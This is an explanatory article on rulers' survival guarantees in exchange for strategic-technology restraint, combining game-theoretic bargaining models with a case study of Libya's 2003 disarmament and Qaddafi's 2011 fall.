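# Promising rulers survival in exchange for restraint in strategic technology

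## The bargain: what a ruler gives up and what he is promised

States sometimes agree to give up, or never to build, a technology that could change the balance of power between them. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example of such a strategic technology, and very capable AI may become another. Any such agreement needs the consent of the ruler whose state gives something up, and he has reason to hesitate, because disarming may make it easier for foreign governments or rivals at home to overthrow him. Negotiators have therefore sometimes offered, along with trade and money, a promise about the ruler or his government: the other side will not invade, will not back his overthrow, or will let him leave for a safe exile. Questions about such promises came up repeatedly in American dealings with Cuba, Libya and North Korea.

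In economics, a side payment is something of value that one party gives another so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Unlike money, which a ruler can count when it arrives, a promise of survival has a value that depends on what the giver does ten years later, quite possibly under a different president and in a crisis nobody foresaw. Analyzing the bargain therefore means working out whether the ruler gains enough by accepting and whether the other side will still want to keep its word once he has.

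### Good for the country, bad for its ruler

Most formal work on war starts from the puzzle of why wars happen when fighting destroys wealth and lives, and some settlement should therefore leave both sides better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, listed one simple answer: the leaders who order a war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He thought this very important in practice but set it aside, because he wanted to explain why even states that act like single rational persons fail to reach a settlement.

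In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias as his share of the spoils of war divided by his share of the wealth the war puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as his country would, while one with a higher bias sees more gain in it than the country does. The spoils can include glory and power as well as money. The bias can also fall below 1, as with an elected leader who expects to lose office if he loses the war.

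In one of their examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys a tenth of each side's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of what the loser had. Each country as a whole can expect to lose 10 by fighting, because the equal chances of gaining and losing 40 cancel out. An unbiased leader, whose bias is 1, therefore stays at home and would pay up to 10 to keep the peace. A biased leader multiplies the expected gain of 20 by his bias and weighs it against an expected loss of 30, so he attacks once his bias passes 1.5. With a bias of 3, he will accept peace for a payment of 10, the most that an unbiased neighbour will offer. If his bias is any higher, no transfer prevents the war. Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that keeps the peace, provided the one who is paid can commit himself not to attack afterwards.

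The model concerns war, but its ratio also applies to disarmament, where the bias tends to run in the opposite direction. Suppose a deal brings a country 100 in trade and puts 20 at risk by weakening its defences. The country comes out 80 ahead, but its ruler collects only 5 percent of the gains and bears half of the risk, because invaders or coup plotters would target him first. He stands to gain 5 and lose 10, so he refuses. Making up the missing 5 through the national treasury would take another 100, since only a twentieth of it reaches him. Paying him 5 directly would have the same effect on him. Jackson and Morelli noted that letting one country buy off another's leader gives a transfer more leverage, although the leaders' biases may still be too great for it to overcome.

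Robert Litwak, who had worked on non-proliferation for the US National Security Council, described the same gap without using algebra. After the Cold War, Western governments offered integration into the world economy as a reward for nuclear restraint. Litwak (2003), in *Non-proliferation and the Dilemmas of Regime Change*, argued that the rulers of Iran and North Korea resisted because they saw the reward itself as a threat. Integration could spare their societies an economic crisis, but it would very likely endanger their own hold on power. If he was right, some terms that make a deal attractive to a population make it worse for the ruler who has to sign it.

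Rulers face this problem to different degrees. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, models elites who block new technologies and institutions because they fear that change will lead to their replacement. In the model, elites seldom block change when they face strong political competition or are so entrenched that change hardly threatens them. They block it when they have few open rivals but a shaky hold on power. For arms agreements, this suggests that insecure autocrats are the rulers who most need a promise of survival, but also that they are hard to make promises to, because they may fall whatever anyone abroad does.

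If side payments go to rulers whose interests differ from those of their people, a country can gain by having such a ruler. In Jackson and Morelli's example, a country with a biased leader collects 10 from a neighbour whose leader is unbiased, so an ordinary citizen would prefer a biased leader, as long as he isn't so biased that he starts real wars. Although citizens do not choose dictators this way, a dictator has a similar motive to seem harder to satisfy than he is. He also has to be able to carry out his threat. According to the lecture notes in Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a state gets concessions for not building a weapon only if it would otherwise build one. If the weapon's cost or the danger of a preventive attack would stop it anyway, its opponents don't need to offer anything.

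### What a promise can protect

A promise of protection can cover the state, the regime or the person, and one can be harmed without the others more easily than diplomatic language implies. A foreign army that seizes a province harms the state but may leave the government in power. A revolution can end the regime without changing the borders. A palace coup can send the ruler to prison while his party, generals and secret police stay in place.

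Promises about the state's security can be assurances or guarantees. A security assurance is a political pledge not to attack, or to consult if an attack comes, with no duty to fight. A security guarantee commits its giver to defend the other party, by force if needed. A regime-survival guarantee is a promise not to overthrow a government, or to protect it from overthrow. A personal guarantee covers the ruler himself, through exile, immunity from prosecution or a safe retirement.

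| Form | What the giver undertakes | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression pledge | Not to attack | The state, and the regime against invasion | Coups, revolts, sanctions, help to rebels |
| Defense pact | To fight alongside the other party if someone attacks it | The state, and the regime against invasion | Most dangers that begin at home |
| Patron's protection | To keep the government in place with troops, money or police help | The regime, and usually the ruler | The patron's own decline or change of mind |
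| Exile or immunity | To shelter the ruler, or not to prosecute him | The person | The regime; courts and governments that took no part in the deal |
| Money | To pay, or to lift sanctions | Nothing directly | Everything, except where the ruler can buy loyalty with it |

The danger a ruler fears matters more than the wording of the pledge. Litwak credits American guarantees with keeping Germany, Japan and South Korea from nuclear weapons. All three countries feared a strong neighbour, and a pledge to respect or defend the border addresses that fear. It does little for a ruler who fears his own officers or a foreign-funded crowd in the capital. He needs a promise about the regime, which is harder to write because encouraging an opposition movement is a matter of degree, while anyone can observe an invasion. Democracies in particular cannot easily promise that their newspapers, exile communities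 and parliaments will keep quiet.

### The ruler's calculation

How much would a ruler want in return for accepting more danger? Let b be his private benefits, meaning what he personally gains from a year in office. Let s be the chance that he is still in power a year later, so the removal risk, his yearly chance of losing power, is 1 − s. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit that arrives next year.

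This year he receives b. With probability s he begins next year in the same position, which is worth as much then as office is worth now. So the value of office, V, satisfies V = b + d·s·V, and solving for V gives

V = b / (1 − d·s).

If b = 100, d = 0.95 and the risk of removal is 2 percent, office is worth 100 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.98), or about 1,449. If disarming raises the risk to 5 percent, office is worth only about 1,026. To be as well off as before, the ruler would then need about 141 a year in private benefits, 41 percent more, for as long as he rules.

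| Removal risk after disarming | Value of office at 100 a year | Yearly benefits that leave him no worse off |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 1,449 | 100 |
| 3% | 1,274 | 114 |
| 5% | 1,026 | 141 |
| 10% | 690 | 210 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real ruler's accounts, but they show why a small change in risk is worth so much to a ruler. Leaving aside old age, he can expect to last fifty years at an annual risk of 2 percent and twenty years at 5 percent.

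How much more a ruler would want also depends on his patience and his current risk of removal. An impatient ruler, with a discount factor of 0.8, would want only 11 percent more for the same three-point rise in removal risk. A ruler whose risk is already 20 percent, and would rise to 23 if he disarmed, needs about 12 percent more. The deal has to offer more to a patient, secure ruler whom it would make insecure. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's result about entrenched elites, who accept change because it barely affects their risk, whereas here the three-point rise is assumed.

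The formula assumes that losing office is worth zero, which is generous for some rulers. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), made the fate of fallen leaders part of their model. A leader makes more concessions for peace, they argued, when the outcome affects his tenure less and when losing office brings milder punishment. Their theory successfully predicted which kinds of nondemocratic regime became involved in wars. That is evidence about war and only indirectly about disarmament, but the mechanism is simple to add. If x is the value of life after office, then

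V = (b + d·(1 − s)·x) / (1 − d·s).

If a ruler expects to be executed after losing office, x might be −1,000, and he then loses 62 a year instead of 41 when the risk rises from 2 to 5 percent. A personal guarantee raises x. Suppose losing office is worth zero to a ruler, and the deal offers him a safe exile he would not otherwise have. If that exile is worth about 870 to him, or 60 percent of the value of secure office, it offsets the three-point increase without any payment. Few exiles would be worth that much to a man who has run a country, which is one reason to doubt that exile alone will often persuade a ruler to give up a weapons programme.

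A negotiator can raise b with money, s with a regime-survival guarantee, and x with a personal guarantee. The survival guarantee looks by far the cheapest to offer, because a promise not to do something requires no spending on the day it is made. But it raises s only if it will hold.

### The guarantor's calculation

Call the side that gives the promise the guarantor, even where it has promised no more than to leave the ruler alone. Let G be what it would gain by removing him, C the cost of doing so, and R the cost of a broken word. The promise holds only while

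G ≤ C + R.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that C is 100 and G is 5 before the ruler disarms. The guarantor has no wish to attack, and the promise adds nothing, because the weapon already protects the ruler with 95 to spare. Disarmament brings C down to 10. With G still at 5, the promise holds even if R is zero, and it may go on holding for years. Then a crisis comes, perhaps an uprising and a massacre, and G jumps to 40. The guarantor would now lose 10 and gain 40 by removing the ruler, so R must be at least 30 or the promise fails. Had the ruler kept the weapon, he would have been safe in the same crisis, because C would still have been 100. The promise therefore faces its first real test long after the signing, when the ruler has already disarmed.

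R has several ingredients. One is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public promise. Another is the loss of later bargains. Jackson and Morelli observe that a state that expects to deal with many others over time has reason to keep its word to each, because it can then keep making deals where it would otherwise have to fight. Other signatories might also retaliate. But R can change after the signing. Breaking a promise to a popular foreign government does a leader serious political damage, but his own voters may thank him for breaking one to a ruler whose police are shooting demonstrators on television. The event that raises G can therefore also lower R. This is the usual reading of the fate of Muammar Qaddafi, who gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003 and fell in 2011 amid Western air strikes.

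Suppose that a crisis big enough to lift G to 40 has a 3 percent chance of occurring in any year, that the guarantor's R is below 30, and that the guarantor always succeeds when it acts. Disarming then adds three points to the ruler's annual removal risk, raising it from 2 percent to 5 percent. If the guarantor could somehow raise R above 30 and show the ruler that it had, the added risk would disappear, which would be worth 41 a year to the ruler in the example.

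### Why sincere promises fail

A commitment problem arises when a bargain that both sides want today fails because both can see that one of them will gain by breaking it once circumstances change. This can happen even when both sides are honest, understand each other perfectly and bear no ill will. Fearon made it one of his two main explanations of how rational states end up at war; the other is that states hide their strength and resolve from each other.

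Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Repetition sustains cooperation in many settings but doesn't help here, because a victim must survive a betrayal to answer it. This problem is especially serious for a ruler, because a state usually survives a broken treaty and can punish the other side, while a ruler who is dead or imprisoned cannot.

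Fearon also points out that some of the things states bargain over, such as land, are sources of power, so a state that concedes them will bargain from a weaker position later. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. A war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Giving up a weapons programme is an extreme case of this problem, because the programme's main purpose is to deter attack.

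Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several such stories share one structure. Peaceful bargains fail when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. This threshold can be low. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, a shift of just over eleven percentage points in the chance of victory is enough.

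Powell's account of a later model by Fearon gives some support to the idea that a ruler should disarm in small steps. In that model, the two states never fight if each concession shifts the odds only slightly. They avoid war because the stronger side takes one concession after another, each time leaving the weaker side just indifferent between fighting and giving in. The states do fight when a single concession shifts the odds sharply, as the loss of a mountain pass might, although in Powell's revised version the shift has to be fairly large. Giving up the last usable weapon is plausibly a shift of that size. Similarly, in an example from Jackson and Morelli, paying 10 to an aggressor who cannot commit to peace makes him strong enough to attack anyway, while paying 8 would have kept the peace.

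Even if disarming makes the whole country richer, a ruler needs foreigners to protect him because his countrymen can't credibly promise him a share of the gains and a quiet life. A second model in Powell's article explains why. Two states dispute a territory, and a ruling faction decides for one of them. Fighting and winning would improve the faction's chance of staying in power. Suppose the odds of victory are even, war destroys a tenth of the territory's value, and whichever faction rules must give the other a fifth of what the state holds. The faction has an even chance of keeping power if it settles, and a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. The country as a whole would do better by accepting any share above 45 percent than by going to war. But the faction needs about two thirds to settle, and the other state will concede 55 percent at most. They fight because the faction prefers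 a larger share of a smaller total. Its rivals would promise to make up the difference after taking over, but once in power they would have no reason to keep that promise.

Rulers also struggle to make promises that others believe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its account of the work behind that year's economics prize, describes how an autocrat's promise of reform often fails to convince his subjects, because he can reverse the reform once the pressure on him eases. Ruler and subjects would both gain from a bargain, but neither can trust the other to keep it. An outside power can in principle guarantee such a bargain. In disarmament, however, that power is usually the one that has been threatening the ruler, so its guarantee is less credible than a neutral power's.

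### The assurance dilemma

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this last difficulty the assurance dilemma. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his book on coercion, explains that the steps a state takes to make its threats believable undermine belief in its promise not to punish a target that complies. Every threat that aims to change behaviour contains such a promise. "Disarm or we attack" implies "disarm and we won't". A ruler who expects an attack either way has no reason to disarm. Pauly thinks this helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, by the counts he cites. He attributes Washington's trouble coercing weak countries to its strength.

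A numerical example of the guarantor's inequality helps show where the dilemma comes from. Suppose the guarantor would gain 60 by removing a ruler who defies it and 40 by removing one who has complied. Its threat is credible if it would lose less than 60 by attacking. Its assurance is credible if its losses from attacking and from breaking its word would total at least 40. If it would lose 50 by attacking, the ruler can believe both. If the guarantor then moves bombers and carriers into range so that it would lose only 10 by attacking, its threat becomes slightly more convincing, but its assurance fails unless it would lose at least 30 by breaking its word. If the assurance fails, the ruler no longer has a reason to comply.

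The example also shows that threat and assurance need not always conflict, since there is room for both between 40 and 60. Pauly's view of this trade-off seems to have hardened. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly (2019) argued that the two sometimes depend on different conditions and do not always move together. In the book, he treats the trade-off as built into coercion, though skilled diplomacy can ease it.

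Pauly names three reasons why a ruler might expect punishment even after he complies. One is that demands are often entangled. A government that wants a ruler to give up his weapons usually also objects to his missiles, his treatment of dissidents and his support for militias abroad, and it applies the same sanctions for all of these. He can concede on weapons and still face the sanctions. In terms of the inequality, his compliance has removed only part of G. The remedy is to tie each demand to its own penalty, so that meeting one demand lifts the penalty attached to it.

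The ruler also has to worry about third parties who can punish him on their own, such as allies with larger demands, a legislature that controls sanctions, or an opposition party that expects to win the next election. None of them gave the promise, so they lose little or nothing by breaking it, and R is close to zero for them. Pauly proposes that the coercing government show that it controls these potential spoilers, for instance by keeping them out of the talks. It can do this more easily with an ally than with a future president.

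A concession can also incriminate the ruler who makes it. To give up a secret programme he has to reveal it, which may convince the other side that he is more dangerous or more dishonest than it had supposed. In that case, compliance itself raises G. A coercer can reduce the ruler's fear of this by showing him in advance how much it already knows, so that his admission brings no surprise. The thesis instead proposed letting targets concede out of public view, where they could deny having given in and would lose less reputation.

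Pauly supports the theory with studies of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and finds that targets gave way when their belief in the assurance grew, rather than their belief in the threat. Four cases are few, and threats and assurances tend to arrive together in such cases, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the theory helps explain why rulers have accepted plainly imperfect promises, as any account of these bargains must. Pauly treats every concession as a bet, in which a ruler accepts a larger risk of betrayal to escape a worse punishment. In the earlier table's terms, if keeping the weapon brings sanctions and a threat of war that together put his removal risk at 10 percent, office is worth 690 to him. If disarming lowers that risk to 5 percent, office is worth 1,026, so he can be right to sign even if he expects the guarantor to break its word one day.

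## Libya: disarmament in 2003 and the fall of Qaddafi in 2011

Muammar Qaddafi made a bet of this kind in December 2003, when he gave up his nuclear weapons programme after nine months of secret talks with American and British intelligence officers. He had ruled Libya since a coup in 1969 and had wanted a nuclear bomb for almost as long. He first asked China, Pakistan and India to sell him one, and when they refused he spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to build one. In 2011 Libyans rose against him, NATO aircraft bombed his forces, and rebels killed him.

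The Americans promised Qaddafi much less than he asked for, and he may have had much less to give up than he thought. Both points complicate the story, which people often shorten into a warning never to disarm.

### Defiance, 1986 to 1998

The fullest account of the bargaining is Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of his book on coercion. Pauly admits that the assurance dilemma does not explain the early years. In 1984 the CIA concluded that only Qaddafi's fall would bring lasting change in Libyan policy. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, the United States bombed Libya and hit one of his homes. Qaddafi took the threat seriously, but he continued his weapons program and began to describe nuclear weapons as protection. He said in 1990 that if Libya had missiles that could reach New York, the Americans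 would no longer think of attacking. The United States wanted him gone, and no smaller concession would have satisfied it. In the guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, disarming would not have lowered G much. Nobody promised to spare him, and such a promise would have had little chance of holding.

In December 1988 Libya bombed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 259 people, 189 of them American. The victims' families formed a lobby so powerful that even talking to Libya was politically damaging for American officials. Shortly before the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over the bombing in 1992, Libya tried to offer up its nuclear programme but met little enthusiasm, according to an official whom the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed. Officials in Tripoli concluded that they would gain nothing by disarming. In 1995 they went back to A.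 Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold uranium-enrichment centrifuges on the black market.

Washington and London separated the Lockerbie dispute from the weapons dispute in August 1998. They offered to lift the UN sanctions if Libya sent two Lockerbie suspects for trial in The Hague, while the American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Libya handed the men over in April 1999, and secret talks on weapons began the next month. The arrangement matched Pauly's recommendation of a separate penalty for each demand. It also allowed Washington to drop regime change as an aim. But Washington kept regime change as a threat, and Qaddafi had only its word that this was no longer an aim.

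Qaddafi at first responded to a growing American threat and a doubtful promise of survival by expanding his nuclear program. In 2001, according to his foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, President George W. Bush sent word through Algeria's president that if Libya did not get rid of its weapons, he would destroy them and everything else. That autumn the American diplomat William Burns assured the Libyans that Washington had no interest in overthrowing them, but found them nervous about hidden agendas. At about the same time, Libya paid A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete uranium enrichment plant with ten thousand centrifuges.

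### The secret talks of 2003

In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons of mass destruction. Tobey (2017), who had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructs what followed in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, using interviews with nine former officials, several of whom had negotiated with the Libyans. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, assigned the talks to their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met the Libyans in April, May and August but made little progress. The Libyans wanted a sign of good faith first, and Kappes would offer nothing until the United States could verify that the weapons were gone. In September Qaddafi received the two men in the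 office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He ranted for about 15 minutes, calmed down, said he wanted to "clean the file", and denied having any such weapons.

Early in October, American and British officials diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto. They found thousands of centrifuge components in five containers listed as used machine parts. John Bolton, a hardliner at the State Department who knew nothing of the talks, planned a press conference about the seizure, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. The negotiators instead took their evidence privately to Kusa. Saif al-Islam later said this discretion persuaded his father that they were not looking for a pretext to attack. Within two weeks, a team of American and British experts was in Libya.

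The Libyans hid much from the experts on that visit. In November, at a hotel in the English Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and the head of Libya's nuclear programme discussing their purchases, along with a message from Bush saying he wanted friendship. When the experts returned in December, the Libyans admitted to a weapons programme, surrendered designs for a warhead and disclosed 25 tons of mustard agent. Each time they confessed roughly what the other side already knew. Pauly interprets this as fear of self-incrimination. Qaddafi had expressed a similar fear to Shalgham around the time of the Iraq war, saying the Americans would laugh at Libya, document its weapons and use the evidence against it.

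Very few people knew about the talks. Bush kept them from his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and for months from his secretary of state, Colin Powell. Bolton learned of the deal when the rest of the world did. Israel, whose air force had bombed a target near Tunis in 1985 and might have been able to reach Libya, did not know about the talks, and a committee of its parliament later complained. The secret almost came out at the first meeting, when the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the breakfast room of the Geneva hotel where Kappes was waiting. Kappes's British colleague had to run out and steer the Libyans to another floor.

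Pauly argues that shutting out possible spoilers protected the talks and signalled to Qaddafi that the other side meant to settle, though he concedes that there is little direct evidence that Tripoli read it that way. The limit that mattered more in the end was that Bush could keep a hostile official out of the talks for nine months but could not control the next administration.

After American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq in mid-December, Qaddafi proposed a delay and asked for assurances that the United States would not come after him. His hesitation suggests that fear was not his only motive. Meanwhile, his negotiators spent six hours in a London club resisting any statement that named the weapons. Blair then telephoned him, on 17 December according to Pauly's text but on the 18th according to Pauly's table of meetings and Tobey. Qaddafi said that he did not want to seem to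 have given in to the United States, and that he feared an attack once he admitted to the weapons. Blair told him that a clear admission and a commitment to eliminate them would bring a positive response. On 19 December Shalgham announced that Libya was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and Qaddafi endorsed the announcement in a single written sentence.

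### What Libya gave and what it got

An American transport plane left Libya in January 2004 with two tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, along with missile guidance sets and the most important centrifuge parts. A ship took the heavier equipment in March, including components for thousands more centrifuges, a uranium conversion plant, and Scud-C missiles with their launchers. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) also lists more than 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium among the items removed, and reports that Libya opened ten secret sites to foreign officials. Libya also destroyed more than 3,000 empty chemical munitions. But after Qaddafi's fall, Tobey reports, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had kept and not declared.

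In return, the United States lifted its remaining sanctions in September 2004, according to Cirincione and Prasad, and released about $1 billion in frozen assets. Pauly instead dates the lifting of most sanctions to April 2005. Full diplomatic relations followed in May 2006. By the end of June, the United States had removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and in 2007 Libya won a seat on the Security Council.

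Early in the talks, Libya's negotiators asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, but they did not get them. They were told that Libya had to disarm first, and the United States never put a security assurance in writing afterwards. Bush's rule was that Libya could rejoin "the community of nations" if it declared everything and dismantled it irreversibly, and that his negotiators would promise nothing more. Qaddafi had to rely on a series of statements, some of which carried much more weight than others.

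| Date | Who gave it | What it amounted to | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2001 | William Burns | Washington has no interest in regime change | Spoken, in secret talks |
| November 2003 | Bush | A personal wish for friendship | Private message |
| December 2003 | Blair | A positive response if Libya admits to its weapons and eliminates them | Telephone call |
| 19 December 2003 | Bush | An open path to better relations for leaders who give up such weapons | Public statement |
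| 26 June 2006 | Britain | No force against Libya's political independence, no stirring up of unrest | Signed letter |

Of these, only the signed letter resembles a treaty. Jones Parry (2006), Britain's ambassador to the UN, sent the full text of this Joint Letter on Peace and Security to the Security Council in *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006*. Britain and Libya pledged not to use or threaten force against each other's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. They recalled their commitment not to organise or encourage civil unrest in each other's country, and agreed to settle disputes by negotiation without interfering in domestic affairs. Britain also pledged to ask the Security Council to act if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, or threatened to, and offered to help strengthen Libya's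 defences.

This was a security assurance rather than a guarantee, since Britain took on no duty to fight for Libya. Britain also did not promise to keep Qaddafi in power. The clause on civil unrest comes closest to the danger he feared, but it committed Britain only to stay out of a revolt, not to help him suppress one. The United States had no plans for a similar agreement. That August, an American official said it was premature to consider any arrangement involving Washington directly, according to *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* (Nguyen, 2006).

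Saif al-Islam described the deal very differently, telling a Saudi-owned newspaper at the time that the United States "has committed itself to defend us" (Cigar 2012, *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament*). No other evidence supports this. He may have believed it, or been answering critics in the Arab press, some of whom accused his father of giving away a valuable programme for nothing. Braut-Hegghammer, in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, thinks it is unclear what the negotiators promised and how each side understood it. The Americans and British signalled that they would sell Libya military equipment, and Libya clearly wanted a strong commitment to the regime's survival.

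The Libyans came to regret the deal while the other side was still keeping to it. In November 2004 Qaddafi complained that he needed more security guarantees and help with civilian technology, and that his treatment gave Iran and North Korea little reason to disarm. The officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated and humiliated. In 2009 Qaddafi held up a shipment of enriched uranium that he had agreed to send abroad. One explanation was that he was angry because he had not been able to pitch his tent when he visited the UN General Assembly. His son blamed slow progress on trade, arms sales and "respect".

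### Why he agreed

Libya had offered to discuss its nuclear programme in the 1990s, approached MI6 before the invasion of Iraq, and revealed its most secret work before Saddam's capture. The capture then made Qaddafi hesitate. Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, nevertheless told voters in 2004 that the Iraq war had frightened Qaddafi into disarming, and Cheney liked to point out that Libya's announcement came five days after the capture. The earlier contacts weaken that claim, but fear probably still played some part. About 250,000 American troops were in the region, graffiti in Tripoli warned that Qaddafi would be next after Saddam, and Shalgham thought that Bush's message of 2001 had decided the matter.

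Cirincione and Prasad think it more likely that Qaddafi had concluded he needed Western contracts and markets more than he needed the weapons. Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak, and a quarter of its workforce was unemployed. This explains why he wanted a deal, but it explains less well why he took one in December 2003 rather than in 1999 or 2001, when the sanctions were also hurting Libya.

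Pauly argues that assurance was what had been missing, and the order of events partly supports him, because the concessions came after the Americans and British had shared what they knew and kept it quiet. The centrifuge parts and the recording showed Kusa that the negotiators were not preparing a case for war, but they also showed him that the programme was no longer secret and that informers had penetrated Khan's network. Tobey puts more weight on this second effect and thinks the intelligence probably convinced Tripoli that the programme could not have succeeded anyway. If so, Qaddafi would have had reason to give it up for less. Both effects favoured disarmament, and only testimony about what Qaddafi was thinking could separate them.

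Much of that testimony comes from Saif al-Islam. He told *Time* magazine that his father "suspected an ambush", in which the West would take away his only deterrent and withhold the rewards, and that the handling of the *BBC China* had shown the Libyans they were dealing with sincere people. He was not a neutral witness. He was his father's likely heir and had opened the channel himself, so he had reason to describe the deal as a friendship when it was new and as a betrayal once the bombing began. His most useful statement, reported by Braut-Hegghammer, served neither purpose. He said one of his father's hardest worries was that giving up the programme would make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising against him. Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials years before the uprising, so this is probably not hindsight. If so, Qaddafi foresaw the danger and accepted the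 deal without protection against it. Saif al-Islam can give no further testimony, because gunmen reportedly shot him dead at his compound in Zintan in February 2026 (Chatham House, *The killing of Saif al-Islam Gaddafi*, 2026).

How much Qaddafi gave up depends on how advanced his nuclear programme was. Braut-Hegghammer describes initiatives that collapsed one after another, mostly because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. For instance, a uranium conversion plant from Japan arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions and remained unassembled until 1998. By 2002 Libya had one working group of nine centrifuges, which it had tested only without uranium.

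Pauly objects that Libya did not act as if it knew its nuclear purchases were worthless. It was paying for thousands of advanced centrifuges and had obtained a Chinese warhead design. Some Libyan officials did tell Braut-Hegghammer that there had never been much of a programme and that Libya had done well out of the deal. But Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme both put Libya five years from a bomb in 2003, an estimate Braut-Hegghammer considers clearly unrealistic. The two scholars disagree less than they seem to, because Pauly is asking how much Qaddafi believed he was giving up, while Braut-Hegghammer is assessing the programme's actual value.

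### The intervention of 2011

When the revolt began in February 2011, Western governments were still pursuing reconciliation with Qaddafi. William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, dates the change in policy to late that month in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence*. According to transcripts released by a parliamentary committee and reported by TIME, Blair, by then an international envoy to the Middle East, telephoned Qaddafi and told him that if he had "a safe place to go" he should go there, because the conflict would not end peacefully. Qaddafi answered that al-Qaeda was attacking his country, and stayed. The Security Council also referred Libya to the International Criminal Court, which made it harder for anyone to promise him a safe retirement.

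By mid-March 2011 Qaddafi's forces were closing in on Benghazi, a centre of the revolt in the east. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) records ten votes in favour, none against and five abstentions on a resolution that authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and excluded a foreign occupation force. Supporting governments stressed that protecting civilians was the only aim. Russia, which abstained with China, Germany, India and Brazil, complained that nobody had explained the limits of the operation. American strikes began two days after the vote, and NATO took over at the end of the month.

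The intervention's aim soon grew beyond protecting civilians. Lord Richards, then head of Britain's armed forces, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that people came to realise that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Qaddafi and his regime. According to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*, the committee found that Prime Minister David Cameron had turned a limited intervention into an opportunist policy of regime change. Opposition forces drove Qaddafi from power, and he went into hiding. He died in October, according to HuffPost UK's *Transcripts Of Tony Blair's Chats With Gaddafi*.

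Pauly reviewed the memoirs of President Obama and the officials who advised him on the intervention, and found that the 2003 bargain had almost no part in the decision. Robert Gates and Joe Biden argued against intervening, Hillary Clinton and Susan Rice argued for it, and none of them appears to have mentioned Libya's disarmament. The issue came up only when Obama turned to the junior staff, a few of whom worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. The discussion then moved on to supporting democratic protests. Interviews by the *New York Times* with more than half a dozen participants support this account. Memoirs are selective, and official records may yet change the account, but anyone who had raised the matter would have had good reason to say so later.

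### Broken promise, or a promise that never covered this

Pauly argues that Britain broke a signed commitment and that the United States broke the assurance that had induced Qaddafi to disarm. Ludovica Castelli, writing for the Stimson Center, likewise puts Libya among the disarmament deals that ended in betrayal. Their case is strong. Britain had pledged not to use force against Libya's political independence, then joined a campaign that ended the Libyan government. In 2003 Bush had offered better relations to leaders who gave up their weapons, without requiring that they also treat their people decently. Everyone in those talks knew what kind of ruler Qaddafi was. He could expect to meet a revolt with violence some day, and a promise of safety that lapsed when he did so would not have protected him when he needed it.

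Defenders of the intervention can answer that Qaddafi received what he was offered. He gave up weapons in exchange for trade and recognition, and he got both. He asked for a security guarantee and did not get one, so he can't have been relying on it. The Joint Letter's ban on force refers to the purposes of the United Nations, and its second paragraph commits both governments to promoting human rights. The Security Council had also authorised the force that Britain used. On this view, no reasonable reader would take a pledge not to attack a country over its weapons as permission for its ruler to massacre a city.

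The second argument seems stronger for the United States than for Britain, and for the first week of bombing than for the last. A mandate to protect civilians plainly covered strikes on the columns approaching Benghazi. It is much harder to read that mandate as authorizing bombing until the government fell, or to reconcile that outcome with a written promise to respect Libya's political independence.

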